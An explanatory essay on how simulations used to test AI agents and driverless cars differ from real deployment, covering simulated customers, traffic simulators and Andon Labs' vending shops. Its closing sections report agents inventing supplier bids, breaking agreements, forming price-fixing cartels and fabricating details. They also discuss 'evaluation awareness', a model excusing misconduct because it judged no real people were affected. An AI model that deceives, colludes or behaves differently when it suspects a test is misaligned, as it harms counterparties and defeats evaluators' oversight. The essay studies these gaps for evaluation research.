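A simulated customer could write exactly like a person and still buy when a person would refuse. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) therefore distinguishes communicative fidelity (writing like a person) from decision fidelity (deciding like one). τ-bench can't test decision fidelity because its simulated customers have an assigned goal and never lose interest in it. Chen's data come from 2,790 conversations between a Chinese matchmaking service's AI sales agent and real customers, mostly parents looking for a partner for their child. The customer paid in 793 of them.

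Chen stopped 374 of these conversations at up to three points each and gave a simulator the customer's profile and the real conversation so far. The simulator then wrote the customer's next message. A language model rated both this message and the real one on a five-point scale: 0 (resisting), 1 (exploring), 2 (engaging), 3 (considering) and 4 (deciding to buy).

The simulated messages averaged 0.40 points too high for customers who never bought and 0.09 too high for those who did. Among non-buyers, 13.5% of simulated messages showed resistance, compared with 25.1% of real ones, and 40.1% showed the customer considering a purchase, compared with 21.9%. Where a real customer wrote "Busy", the simulated customer asked the price. Buyers' messages also showed them considering a purchase more often in simulation (46.6%, compared with 33.7%). The average obscures this difference, which counts against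 Chen's conclusion that simulators reproduce buyers almost exactly.

Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested, impatient or perfunctory. Its average error over all customers went from +0.24 to −0.04. The error was now +0.10 for non-buyers and −0.19 for buyers, so the gap between the two groups' errors had hardly changed. Chen takes this as evidence that the simulator had learned to act uninterested without learning which customers should.

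That inference is doubtful, because even an ideal simulator would show such a difference. Suppose at some point in the conversation half of the customers are considering buying (scored 3) and will buy, while the other half are resisting (scored 0) and won't. A simulator that gives each reply half the time matches these customers perfectly as a group. But its average score is 1.5, which is 1.5 too high for the non-buyers and 1.5 too low for the buyers. Real customers know their own intentions, but the simulator has only the profile and the conversation so far. Chen's measure counts this missing information as a fault in the simulator's behaviour.

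The objection doesn't affect the original simulator's average error of +0.24, which an ideal simulator would not have. Nor does it explain the gap after sales pitches, when 75.2% of simulated messages but only 45.3% of real ones showed a customer considering a purchase. A developer who trained a sales agent with this simulator would reward it for pitching too often. Despite the paper's title, the experiment does not test walking away, because Chen compared messages only at points where the real customer had replied.

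### Which people does a simulator resemble?

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria work through 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks with a GPT-4o agent. The American participants identified themselves as either White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with the first group and 39.4% with the second. The difference remained significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI.

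With simulated users, the agent succeeded in 50.0% of runs on these tasks, which is a good estimate for the first group but about 10 points too high for the second. Among participants aged 55 and over, the two groups' success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. Differences between countries were not significant. The study didn't vary the wording of messages while holding other factors fixed, so it cannot show whether the agent misunderstood the dialect or whether something else about the groups or their conversations mattered.

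The choice of simulator affected the success rate almost as much as the choice of people did. Across all 115 retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

Seshadri and colleagues also report that simulation overstates the difficulty of hard tasks. On tasks where the agent failed all five simulated runs, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with American participants. Part of this gap is a statistical artefact. A task with a true success rate of 20% has about a one-in-three chance of five failures in a row, so some of these tasks would also have looked easier in a second set of simulated runs. Zhou and colleagues largely avoid this problem by measuring difficulty over all 31 simulators.

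### Role-players and faulty tasks

The participants in both τ-bench studies were paid to play customers. They lost nothing if a refund failed, so they may have been more patient than real customers. But they had to learn their goal from written instructions, which they could misread. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators, and attributed 62% of the human failures and 40% of the simulated ones to the user alone. Real customers can also be vague or careless, but they don't have someone else's instructions to misread. The 63.6% success rate in the Carnegie Mellon study may therefore be too low for real customers, which would make simulators appear to inflate success rates more than they do.

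Two details of that study further complicate the comparison. First, GPT-5 screened the human conversations and rejected those it rated as poorly played. In a check of 51 conversations, it rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. If it tended to reject messier conversations, the remaining participants would look more orderly than people really are. Second, the chat window showed participants some of the agent's tool use, which τ-bench hides from simulated customers.

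Later audits found errors in the tasks and automatic checks of this version of τ-bench. Zhou and colleagues reply that people and simulators faced the same tasks. This is a good answer for errors that affect both equally, such as a wrong answer key that makes a task impossible. But Yao and colleagues refined the instructions by running trials with simulated customers until the outcome seemed unambiguous. These trials could miss a phrase that GPT-4 always reads one way but people read in two, which would lower only the human success rate. Repeating the study with corrected instructions would show how large this effect is.

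Neither objection applies to WildChat's users or the matchmaking customers, who had goals of their own. Their conversations also show that simulators are too friendly or too engaged, so the direction of the behavioural gap is well supported. But the evidence for how much simulators inflate success rates comes only from role-players.

Both τ-bench studies also tested people with only one agent, so they can't show whether simulated and real users would rank agents the same way. An opinion article, Hindustan Times' *When AI plays the customer*, proposes testing this by comparing several pairs of agent versions and checking whether the same version does better in simulated and real conversations. It also proposes including dropped calls and unanswered messages in the records used to check simulators, which would cover the customers that Chen's experiment leaves out.

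### Attempts to repair simulators

In a persona prompt based on their own findings, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human rate of 11%, and the simulator gave fewer details early. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, while the human rate was 6%. The calibration error grew from 0.18 to 0.29, and the User-Sim Index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. This was one prompt with one model, so a better prompt might still work. Allowing simulated users to be uninterested, as Chen did, helped more and removed nearly all of the average error.

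When Seshadri and colleagues told a simulator to limit its politeness, calibration improved for speakers of African American Vernacular English and for Indian and Kenyan participants, but worsened for the other two groups. Giving the simulator a local name and home city reduced the calibration error by 7.9 percentage points for Indian participants and increased it by 8.6 points for Kenyan participants. With only 18 tasks and five simulated runs of each, chance could explain much of these changes.

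Models fine-tuned to imitate users have had mixed results. Four of them scored between 46.9 and 67.2 on the User-Sim Index, below the best general-purpose models. But in the coding conversations that Mehri and colleagues studied, the lowest scorer, humanlm-opinion, was about as close to real users as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tasks may explain the difference. A simulated τ-bench customer has to follow a detailed instruction exactly, which Zhou and colleagues think the small fine-tuned models do poorly. A coding user in WildChat has a looser goal, so the simulator's manner matters more. In a preliminary test on writing, Mehri and colleagues also found that a small Qwen model was closer to real users before it was trained as an assistant than afterward. This fits the suspicion that training models to be helpful makes them unlike customers.

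**Combinations.** Mehri and colleagues also drew each conversation at random from one of two simulators. These are the divergences from real users, where lower is better:

| Simulator | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 | 0.226 | 0.459 |
| UserLM-8b | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| GPT-5.4 and UserLM-8b | 0.257 | 0.401 |
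| gemma-4-31B-it | 0.297 | 0.545 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
| gemma-4-31B-it and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.346 | 0.572 |

Combining two simulators helps when each supplies behaviour the other lacks, but it cannot remove a habit they share, such as thanking the assistant too often. Combining Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 closed only about 9% of the distance between the better simulator and the real-user baseline on coding, and less than 2% on writing.

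## How is simulated traffic checked against real roads?

Traffic simulators also have to imitate people, but their developers can compare the simulated behavior with long recordings of real driving. Road traffic is a multi-agent system in which each driver, human or automated, sees only part of the street and has to predict what others will do, including anyone behind a parked van. A driverless car's score in simulation therefore depends heavily on how the simulated drivers, cyclists and pedestrians behave.

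### Log-based and closed-loop tests

In a log-based test, a program compares the system's outputs with a recording, which those outputs cannot change. In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change what happens next. *NuPlan* (2021), a benchmark for planners (the programs that choose a car's path), has three versions:

- In the open-loop version, which is log-based, the planner proposes a path at every moment and the benchmark scores it. The car itself follows the recording whatever the planner proposes.
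- In the non-reactive closed-loop version, the planner drives the tested car, but everyone else repeats their recorded movements.
- In the reactive closed-loop version, a second program drives the other vehicles, so they can respond to the tested car.

An invented example shows how the versions differ. Two cars travel at 15 m/s with a 20-metre gap between them. In the recording, the front driver brakes after three seconds and the driver behind brakes a second later. Both slow at 3 m/s², and they stop 5 metres apart. A planner then takes over the front car and brakes after only one second because a pedestrian is near the kerb. On a real road, the driver behind would again brake a second later, and the cars would stop 5 metres apart.

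The open-loop test shows only that the planner's proposed position after three seconds is 6 metres behind the recorded one. In the non-reactive test, the car behind keeps its recorded speed until the fourth second and hits the tested car 0.7 seconds later. The test counts this collision against the planner, although a real driver behind would have avoided it. *NuPlan* cites earlier work in which behaviour like this accounted for the vast majority of interventions in closed-loop simulation.

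The choice of test can change which planner looks best. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) found that open-loop and closed-loop scores on nuPlan were misaligned. A rule-based planner more than twenty years old beat every leading learned planner in closed loop. The paper's hybrid of a rule-based and a learned planner beat 24 other entries to win that year's nuPlan challenge. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) also found learned planners ahead in open loop and a rule-based one ahead in closed loop.

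Small errors add up only in closed-loop tests. A car whose heading is off by one degree at 15 m/s drifts sideways by about 26 cm every second. In an open-loop test, the recording puts the car back in the human driver's position at each step. In closed loop, the car is about a metre off course after four seconds unless the planner corrects the error. A planner trained on good human driving has seen few examples of such corrections.

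*Towards learning-based planning* acknowledges that the rule-based planner may also have had an unfair advantage, because a similar set of rules drove the other cars. This is much like testing an agent with its training partners, and the planner's lead might shrink among real drivers.

### How the Waymo challenge scores realism

To make the other road users more lifelike, Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, started a public contest called the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. Montali and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, require simulated road users to respond to anything the driverless car does. They define realism as matching the full distribution of human behaviour, so it is not enough to reproduce the most likely path. As *UniMM* (2025) describes it, the scoring works as follows:

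1. The simulator receives one second of a recorded traffic scene.
2. It generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds, with ten updates per second.
3. The scoring program calculates nine measures for the road users. Four describe motion (speed, acceleration, turning speed and turning acceleration), three describe interaction (distance to the nearest object, time to collision, and whether a collision occurs), and two describe road use (distance to the road edge and whether the vehicle leaves the road).
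4. For each measure, the program uses the 32 versions to estimate how likely each value is. It then looks up the likelihood of the value in the recording.
5. A weighted combination of the nine likelihoods gives the realism score, from 0 to 1.

For a measure that changes over time, such as speed, let x₁ to x_T be the recorded values and p̂ the probabilities estimated from the simulated versions. The likelihood score is

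m = exp[(1/T) Σₜ log p̂(xₜ)]

This is the geometric mean of the probabilities. In a simplified case, suppose the real car was travelling at 9.5 m/s at some moment, and 8 of the 32 simulated cars were going between 9 and 10 m/s. The probability for that moment is 8/32, or 0.25.

Even a perfect simulator would score less than 1. If half of all drivers at a junction turn left and half turn right, a simulator that reproduces this exactly gives each recorded turn a probability of 0.5. The scores are therefore useful mainly for comparing simulators, and a score of 0.75 does not mean that the simulated traffic is 75% realistic.

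The winning entry in the 2023 challenge, described in *Multiverse Transformer* (2023), scored 0.5168 for realism. The entry whose paths came closest to the recorded ones scored lower for realism than some others. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports that SUMO, a conventional simulator that moves cars by fixed rules, scored 0.653 on the 2024 version of the challenge. Scores from different years may not be comparable if the scoring changed.

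*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports more recent figures. Agents trained purely by self-play scored 0.68, and adding regularisation, which discourages driving unlike a human's, raised this to 0.725. SMART-tiny, a model trained on 52 days of human driving, scored highest, at 0.755. These are the paper's own results, and entries on the contest's public leaderboard may score higher.

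SMART-tiny also collided more often and completed fewer of its driving tasks than the self-play agents. So three years after the nuPlan finding, a high score for resembling recorded drivers still did not guarantee good closed-loop driving.

### Rare events and reconstructed crashes

A realism score is also a poor guide to rare dangers. Suppose a driver runs a red light in one of every 10,000 recorded scenes, and each scene gets a score between 0 and 1. A simulator in which nobody ever runs a red light can lose points for this only on those scenes, so its average score falls by at most 0.0001.

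The opposite error lowers the score only slightly more. If simulated drivers run red lights in 1% of the generated futures, 100 times too often, the probability left for ordinary outcomes falls by about 1%, so a score of 0.755 would drop to roughly 0.747. But the first simulator would predict no red-light crashes, and the second might predict 100 times too many.

Developers test dangerous situations separately, sometimes by reconstructing real crashes. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle Operating Domain* (2021), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo reconstructed 72 fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. They then ran 91 simulations in which the company's driving software replaced one of the people involved.

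When Waymo's software replaced the road user who had started the conflict, it avoided the crash in all 52 simulations. This is a weak test, since software that obeys traffic laws will not speed or run a red light. Replacing the other road user is a harder test, because the software has to respond to someone else's mistake. It avoided 32 of 39 such crashes and made four less severe. In the remaining three, another vehicle struck the Waymo car from behind.

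Thirty-two out of 39 is 82%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 91%, even if the simulations were exact. Nobody can repeat a fatal crash with a real car to check the simulations, so this is not a paired comparison like those used for robot arms. The sample contains only crashes that human drivers had, so it leaves out any mistakes that only a driverless car would make.

### Hidden pedestrians and failed sensors

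A recording also contains only what the recording car's sensors could detect. If the tested car passes a parked van on a different path, its sensors should cover a different part of the pavement. *NuPlan* does not generate new camera images or laser scans for the new position, so it cannot test whether the car would have detected someone there.

Test designers can instead hide objects on purpose. The EU's rules for approving driverless vehicles, Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, include a test in which a pedestrian steps out at 5 km/h from behind an obstruction in a car park. In another test, called a cut-out, the vehicle ahead swerves and reveals a stationary obstacle. For automated valet parking, where a car parks itself, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* adds objects placed behind curves and on ramps, and moving objects that start out hidden.

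The result of such a test depends largely on the car's speed before the pedestrian comes into view. If the pedestrian appears one metre from the car's path, they reach the path in about 0.7 seconds. A car at 30 km/h travels 6 metres in that time, roughly the distance it would need to stop even if it braked at 6 m/s² without delay. At 10 km/h, it would need less than a metre to stop.

The EU rules let testers introduce sensor faults deliberately and require evidence that the car can cope with faulty sensor data. Engineers can do some of this testing with "hardware-in-the-loop" simulation, in which the car's real computer receives artificial sensor signals. They can cut off a camera's signal just as a pedestrian steps out, without endangering anyone.

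### What happened on public roads

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and Fortune (2025) reports that Waymo cars stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing other drivers to swerve around them.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation before proceeding. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions in one day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo then paused the service. Waymo does not report how many requests arrived late or how many cars stopped, so the 7,000 crossings do not give a failure rate.

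A queue can suddenly fail in this way even if every car behaves as designed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and usually get five. A small outage that raises requests to 15 a minute causes no lasting backlog. At 30 requests a minute, the backlog grows by 10 a minute, so after 15 minutes 150 cars are waiting and a new request takes seven and a half minutes to reach the front. Waymo says its confirmation procedure dated from its early deployment, when it had fewer cars, and had worked in smaller outages.

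A simulation of one car at a dark junction would have missed this problem, because the car would have got its answer promptly. A test would need many cars sharing the same remote staff to find it. The test should also include the phone network, since Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage disrupted mobile service too. Waymo does not say in its account whether that disruption contributed to the delays.

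Waymo's recall over school buses had a different cause. US drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the US vehicle-safety regulator, says that some Waymo cars stopped for a bus and then drove on too early. The software already had a feature to keep the car from blocking buses. An update released in August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, and it began to wrongly classify the car as blocking a stopped bus.

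The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions, and it installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 incidents, including five after Waymo wrote to it on 5 November about software updates. Some of the cars in those five incidents may not have received the fix yet.

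*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigator, the NTSB, describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. A test of the driving software with an assistant who always answered correctly would have missed this failure.

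Both school-bus failures can happen with a single driverless car and no other Waymo nearby, though a large fleet with the same software repeats them in more places. The same is true of the faults in two later recalls. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns cars that might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns cars that might drive at speed into motorway roadworks. The backlog in San Francisco, by contrast, arose because many cars needed help at the same time.

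### What regulators require of a simulation

EU Regulation 2022/1426 sets binding rules for assessing whether a manufacturer's simulation is credible enough to support an application for approval. The assessment covers what the simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the vehicle and its operating conditions. The manufacturer must document the simulation's assumptions, limitations and sources of uncertainty, and justify why the remaining mismatch between simulated and real results is acceptable for the purpose of the test.

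For approval, the authority must carry out or witness a minimum set of tests on a track and on real roads, so simulation alone is not enough. The March 2026 amendment, now in force, lifts the limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year for cars with automated valet parking.

In June 2026, a UN body adopted similar rules, which require test environments, including virtual ones, to meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). The rules have two versions because they fall under two international agreements. The version for countries that approve vehicles before sale is draft UN Regulation No. 185. Countries have six months to object to it, according to a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026). The regulation will take effect after that unless more than a fifth of them object, so it was not yet in force in early October 2026.

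The parallel version, a global technical regulation, covers countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The law firm Sidley explains in its analysis of the draft, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), that the regulation would not automatically change US law and that the US had no comparable federal regulation for driverless vehicles. It thought the US would almost certainly not copy the text into its own rules.

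Neither the EU regulation nor the UN draft appears to set a minimum correlation between simulation and reality. Elliot London writes in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* that the UN draft requires manufacturers to explain discrepancies between simulated and real results, but doesn't specify a level of accuracy and requires only that quality be proportionate to the risk. He works for rFpro, which sells driving simulators and so benefits from stricter demands on them. A fixed threshold would be easy to check, but it could give false confidence because a simulator can match ordinary traffic closely and still simulate rare dangers inaccurately.

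The EU's minimum tests also focus on one automated vehicle at a time. They check that the vehicle does not block traffic by stopping too often, but none of them tests what happens when hundreds of vehicles wait for the same remote staff. A car could therefore pass every listed test even if a fleet of them would come to a standstill in a power cut.

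## What have deployed language-model agents done that their tests did not show?

A language-model agent deals mostly with people and other software, so its test can go wrong by leaving out something a person might say or do. Andon Labs, an AI safety start-up, built a simulated vending business and later several real ones, and comparing them shows this problem.

### The simulated business

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives an agent $500 and a simulated twelve-slot vending machine that costs $2 a day to operate. The agent has to find and order products, set prices and keep the machine stocked. It searches the web and writes emails itself, but passes physical jobs to a second program that stands in for a human worker. Nine models each had five runs of up to 2,000 messages.

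When the agent emails a real wholesaler, GPT-4o writes the reply, using facts about the firm from a web search. Customer purchases are calculated with a formula. GPT-4o sets each product's usual price, normal daily sales and price elasticity, which measures how strongly price affects sales. If a machine normally sells ten cans a day and the elasticity is −2, a price 10% above the usual one cuts expected sales to about eight. The program then adjusts for the weekday, season, weather and range of products, and adds random variation.

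These customers cannot write to the agent, unlike the simulated customers in τ-bench. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test* reports that other AI bots played the customers, but Backlund and Petersson describe only the formula.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218 and OpenAI's o3-mini with $907. One person who did the task for five hours reached $844. However, net worth includes unsold stock at its wholesale price, and only one of the ten runs by the two leading models ended with more cash than the $500 it started with.

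Results also varied widely between runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet increased its net worth in only three of its five runs. In its shortest run, it treated an order as delivered before the goods had arrived and failed to stock the machine. It then announced that the business was closed, and tried to contact the FBI when the daily fee continued.

### The shop in Anthropic's office

In spring 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, let an agent nicknamed Claudius run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Claudius used Claude Sonnet 3.7. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and a tablet for self-checkout. Andon Labs' staff restocked it and, without Claudius knowing, also acted as its wholesaler. The customers were Anthropic employees, who could message Claudius on Slack.

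| | Vending-Bench | Office shop, first phase |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Nine models, the best being Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
| Runs | Five per model | One |
| Customers | A formula | Employees who could request goods and haggle |
| Suppliers | Replies written by GPT-4o | Andon Labs |
| Money | Best model went from $500 to $2,218 on average | Lost money |
| Typical errors | Misread delivery dates, forgotten orders | Sales below cost, needless discounts, invented details |

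Claudius's largest loss began when an employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and others wanted one too. Claudius quoted prices without checking its costs, bought a large number of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. It also gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, then offered them again within days. When another customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind.

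Vending-Bench simulated customers with a formula, so the agent received no messages from them and had no way to reply. The test therefore could not have shown the agent giving in to a request for a discount. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson told PYMNTS that the lack of customer messages and replies was the biggest reason for the difference in performance between the simulation and deployment.

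The simulation did give some warning of a stranger failure. On 1 April, Claudius told customers that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. In both this episode and the simulated appeal to the FBI, the agent formed a false belief and then reported it to the authorities.

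### Why the pair is not a controlled comparison

The two tests used different models, tools, suppliers and customers, so the loss in the office can't be attributed to any one of them. There was also only one office shop, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to increase its net worth in two of five simulated runs, so a single unprofitable shop would be unsurprising even if the simulation were accurate. The types of error are better evidence of a gap than the loss, because the simulation could not produce some of them.

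The office customers weren't typical either. Anthropic reports that its employees immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven real machines, all in the offices of AI companies or related firms, where people tried to trick the agents several times on most days. Andon Labs acknowledges that this may make the setting less realistic. A shop with ordinary customers might lose less to manipulation.

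The seven machines had sold over $14,000 worth of goods by then, and none of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in. One agent sold $50 credits for $1 each, and a customer bought a thousand of them. The same promotion offered a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. The agent estimated that the promotion's orders would have cost about $493,000 to fill and had brought in $40. It cancelled the orders after someone asked whether the promotion was affordable.

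A cleaner comparison would use the same model and tools in both settings and change only the customers. For example, Andon Labs could remove the chat channel from a real machine, so people could only buy or walk away. If the agent then made money, that would support Petersson's explanation.

### A manager for the shopkeeper

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, compare suppliers in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. New instructions required it to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Loss-making weeks became rare, even as the business expanded to New York and London.

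Anthropic counts the compulsory checks among the most effective changes. But it made many changes at once, and employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, so some of the improvement may have come from easier customers.

The second phase also made the shop a multi-agent system by adding a manager agent, called Seymour Cash, that set sales targets and ruled on financial requests. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But the manager approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for each one it refused. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which lose the shop all the revenue from a sale. On some nights, the two agents exchanged messages for hours about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable despite the manager.

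Both agents ran on the same underlying model and had many of the same weaknesses. An example with invented numbers shows why that matters. Suppose that Claudius proposes a bad deal 10% of the time. A manager that catches nine in ten bad deals, whatever their type, lets through 1%. If the manager instead misses every deal in the half that exploits a shared weakness, and catches nine in ten of the rest, the rate is

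0.10 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 5.5%

A developer who tested each agent alone, on different sets of deals, would not learn how much the agents' mistakes overlap. A third agent, which designed and ordered custom clothing, was more successful. Anthropic thinks a clear division of roles helped.

Andon Labs also found that combining agents led some of them to use increasingly dramatic language as they exchanged messages with themselves and each other. In one case, customers wanted refunds that only Andon Labs' staff could make, and the staff did not respond for some time. The manager agent wrote of an "apocalypse" and created many meaningless notes and tasks. In Vending-Bench, the program that does the physical work runs whenever the agent calls it, so an agent never has to deal with a colleague who doesn't respond. Over several months, however, Andon Labs saw no agent try to overrule or bypass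 the manager.

Claudius remained easy to mislead. An employee proposed fixing a price in advance for onions to be delivered in January, and both agents were ready to agree until someone told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Another employee claimed, without evidence, that his whole department had voted for a particular name for the manager agent. Claudius believed him and, after further prompting, announced that a staff member had become the company's chief executive.

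Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the system. According to Futurism, the agents there started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and ran out of money.

### Vending-Bench 2 and a real store

Andon Labs put some of these lessons into a new simulation, Vending-Bench 2. It includes suppliers who act against the agent's interests, late or failed deliveries, and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. A run lasts a simulated year, and the score is the money in the bank at the end, so unsold stock no longer counts.

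TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 set a record in July 2026 with an average final balance of $11,182. That is 18% of the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could earn, though nobody earned that sum in a test. TechRepublic describes the runs as competitive, so the record may come from Vending-Bench Arena, a version with several rival agents, where competition could lower what any strategy earns.

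Claude Opus 5 invented rival bids when negotiating with suppliers, ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, and broke 11 agreements with other agents, according to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's internal business simulations.

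Andon Labs' real store showed almost the opposite problem. Andon Market opened in San Francisco in April 2026, run by an agent called Luna that orders goods, sets prices and schedules staff. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes human attendants who greet customers and restock the shelves. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that one employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts before Luna acted. Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for policies and consider whether the employee was still suitable.

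In July, when Luna was running on Claude Fable 5, an employee opened the store 91 minutes late and Luna recorded "no issue". The same model had fixed prices in simulation, but in the store it was a lenient manager. Bargaining with rival sellers and supervising an employee are different tasks, so this comparison doesn't measure a sim-to-real gap. But a developer who had seen only the simulated price-fixing might have prepared for a ruthless manager and overlooked the risk of a passive one.

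The store has also lost money. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna predicted a profit within three months, although the founders thought this unlikely. After about five months, just over $60,000 of the initial $100,000 remained, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). Revenue was about $20,000, and the AI model alone had cost about as much. Luna charged $48 for a book that normally sells for $25.

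Andon Labs is probably paying some costs separately, which would make the true loss larger. If the revenue went back into the budget, total spending from the budget was just under $60,000. Five months' rent at $7,500 a month and the cost of the model would account for about $57,500 of that, leaving less than $2,500 for all stock and wages.

The result also depended on people at Andon Labs and in the store. etailment reports that Andon Labs had to step in several times because Luna did not reliably follow employment law. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an employee who told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist. In photographs of the floor, Luna has repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover for a loose coaster and asked staff to remove it. The same agent might do worse with less patient or less capable staff.

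PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) gives a more favourable account of a second business, a Stockholm café run by an agent called Mona. The article, published in May, looks at the café's first two weeks, too short a period to show whether it can cover its costs. Andon Labs has since opened a waiting list for the software that runs its businesses. If many outside companies use it and publish their results, researchers could compare simulations with many real businesses.

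### Agents that recognise a test

The contrast between the cartels and the lenient manager could also arise if agents recognised the simulation and behaved differently in it. Researchers call such recognition "evaluation awareness" when it shows in a model's reasoning or answers. Unlike an error in simulating friction or customer demand, it creates a gap that depends on the model being tested, so a gap can appear with a newer model even if the simulator hasn't changed.

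Let a be the rate of some behaviour, such as honest dealing, when the model treats its situation as a test, and b the rate when it does not. Suppose the model suspects a test in a share r_s of simulated runs and a share r_r of real ones. If nothing else differs, the simulated rate is r_s·a + (1 − r_s)·b, the real rate has the same form, and the gap is

G = (r_s − r_r)(a − b)

In an invented example, a model deals honestly 95% of the time when it suspects a test and 80% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 60% of simulated cases and 10% of real ones, the simulation overstates its honest dealing by 7.5 percentage points. The gap would be zero if suspicion didn't change the model's behaviour, even if it recognised every test, or if it suspected a test equally often in deployment. These four rates vary between models, so evaluation awareness can also cause a simulation to rank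 models in the wrong order.

A real setting can also look like a test. In Anthropic's office, the wholesaler was actually Andon Labs, and Claudius used Slack although its instructions specified email. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that the models in the July runs identified their setting as a simulation, but Andon Labs' co-founder doubts that they can reliably tell simulation from reality.

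The simplest way to detect evaluation awareness is to search a model's written reasoning for statements that the situation is a test, often using a second model. The share of runs with such a statement is the rate of voiced recognition, which misses any recognition the model doesn't write down. Researchers can also ask a model to sort records of tests from records of real use, or train a classifier on the model's internal activity. These methods estimate how well the model can recognise a test, but they do not measure a − b.

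The post *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* gives examples of how a model reasons when it recognizes that it is in a simulation. Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes excused misconduct by reasoning that no real people were affected, and at other times considered what penalties the simulation might include. It rejected a plan to raise prices together with a rival as "risky and probably against the rules". The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 also refused to collude, but wrote that "ethics and integrity" mattered more than short-term gains.

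Both models would get the same score for refusing to collude. If their written reasons are accurate, though, Claude Opus 4.8 might agree to collude in a real market where it expected no penalty. A refusal in the simulation would then predict less about Opus 4.8's behavior in a real market than about Sonnet 4.5's.

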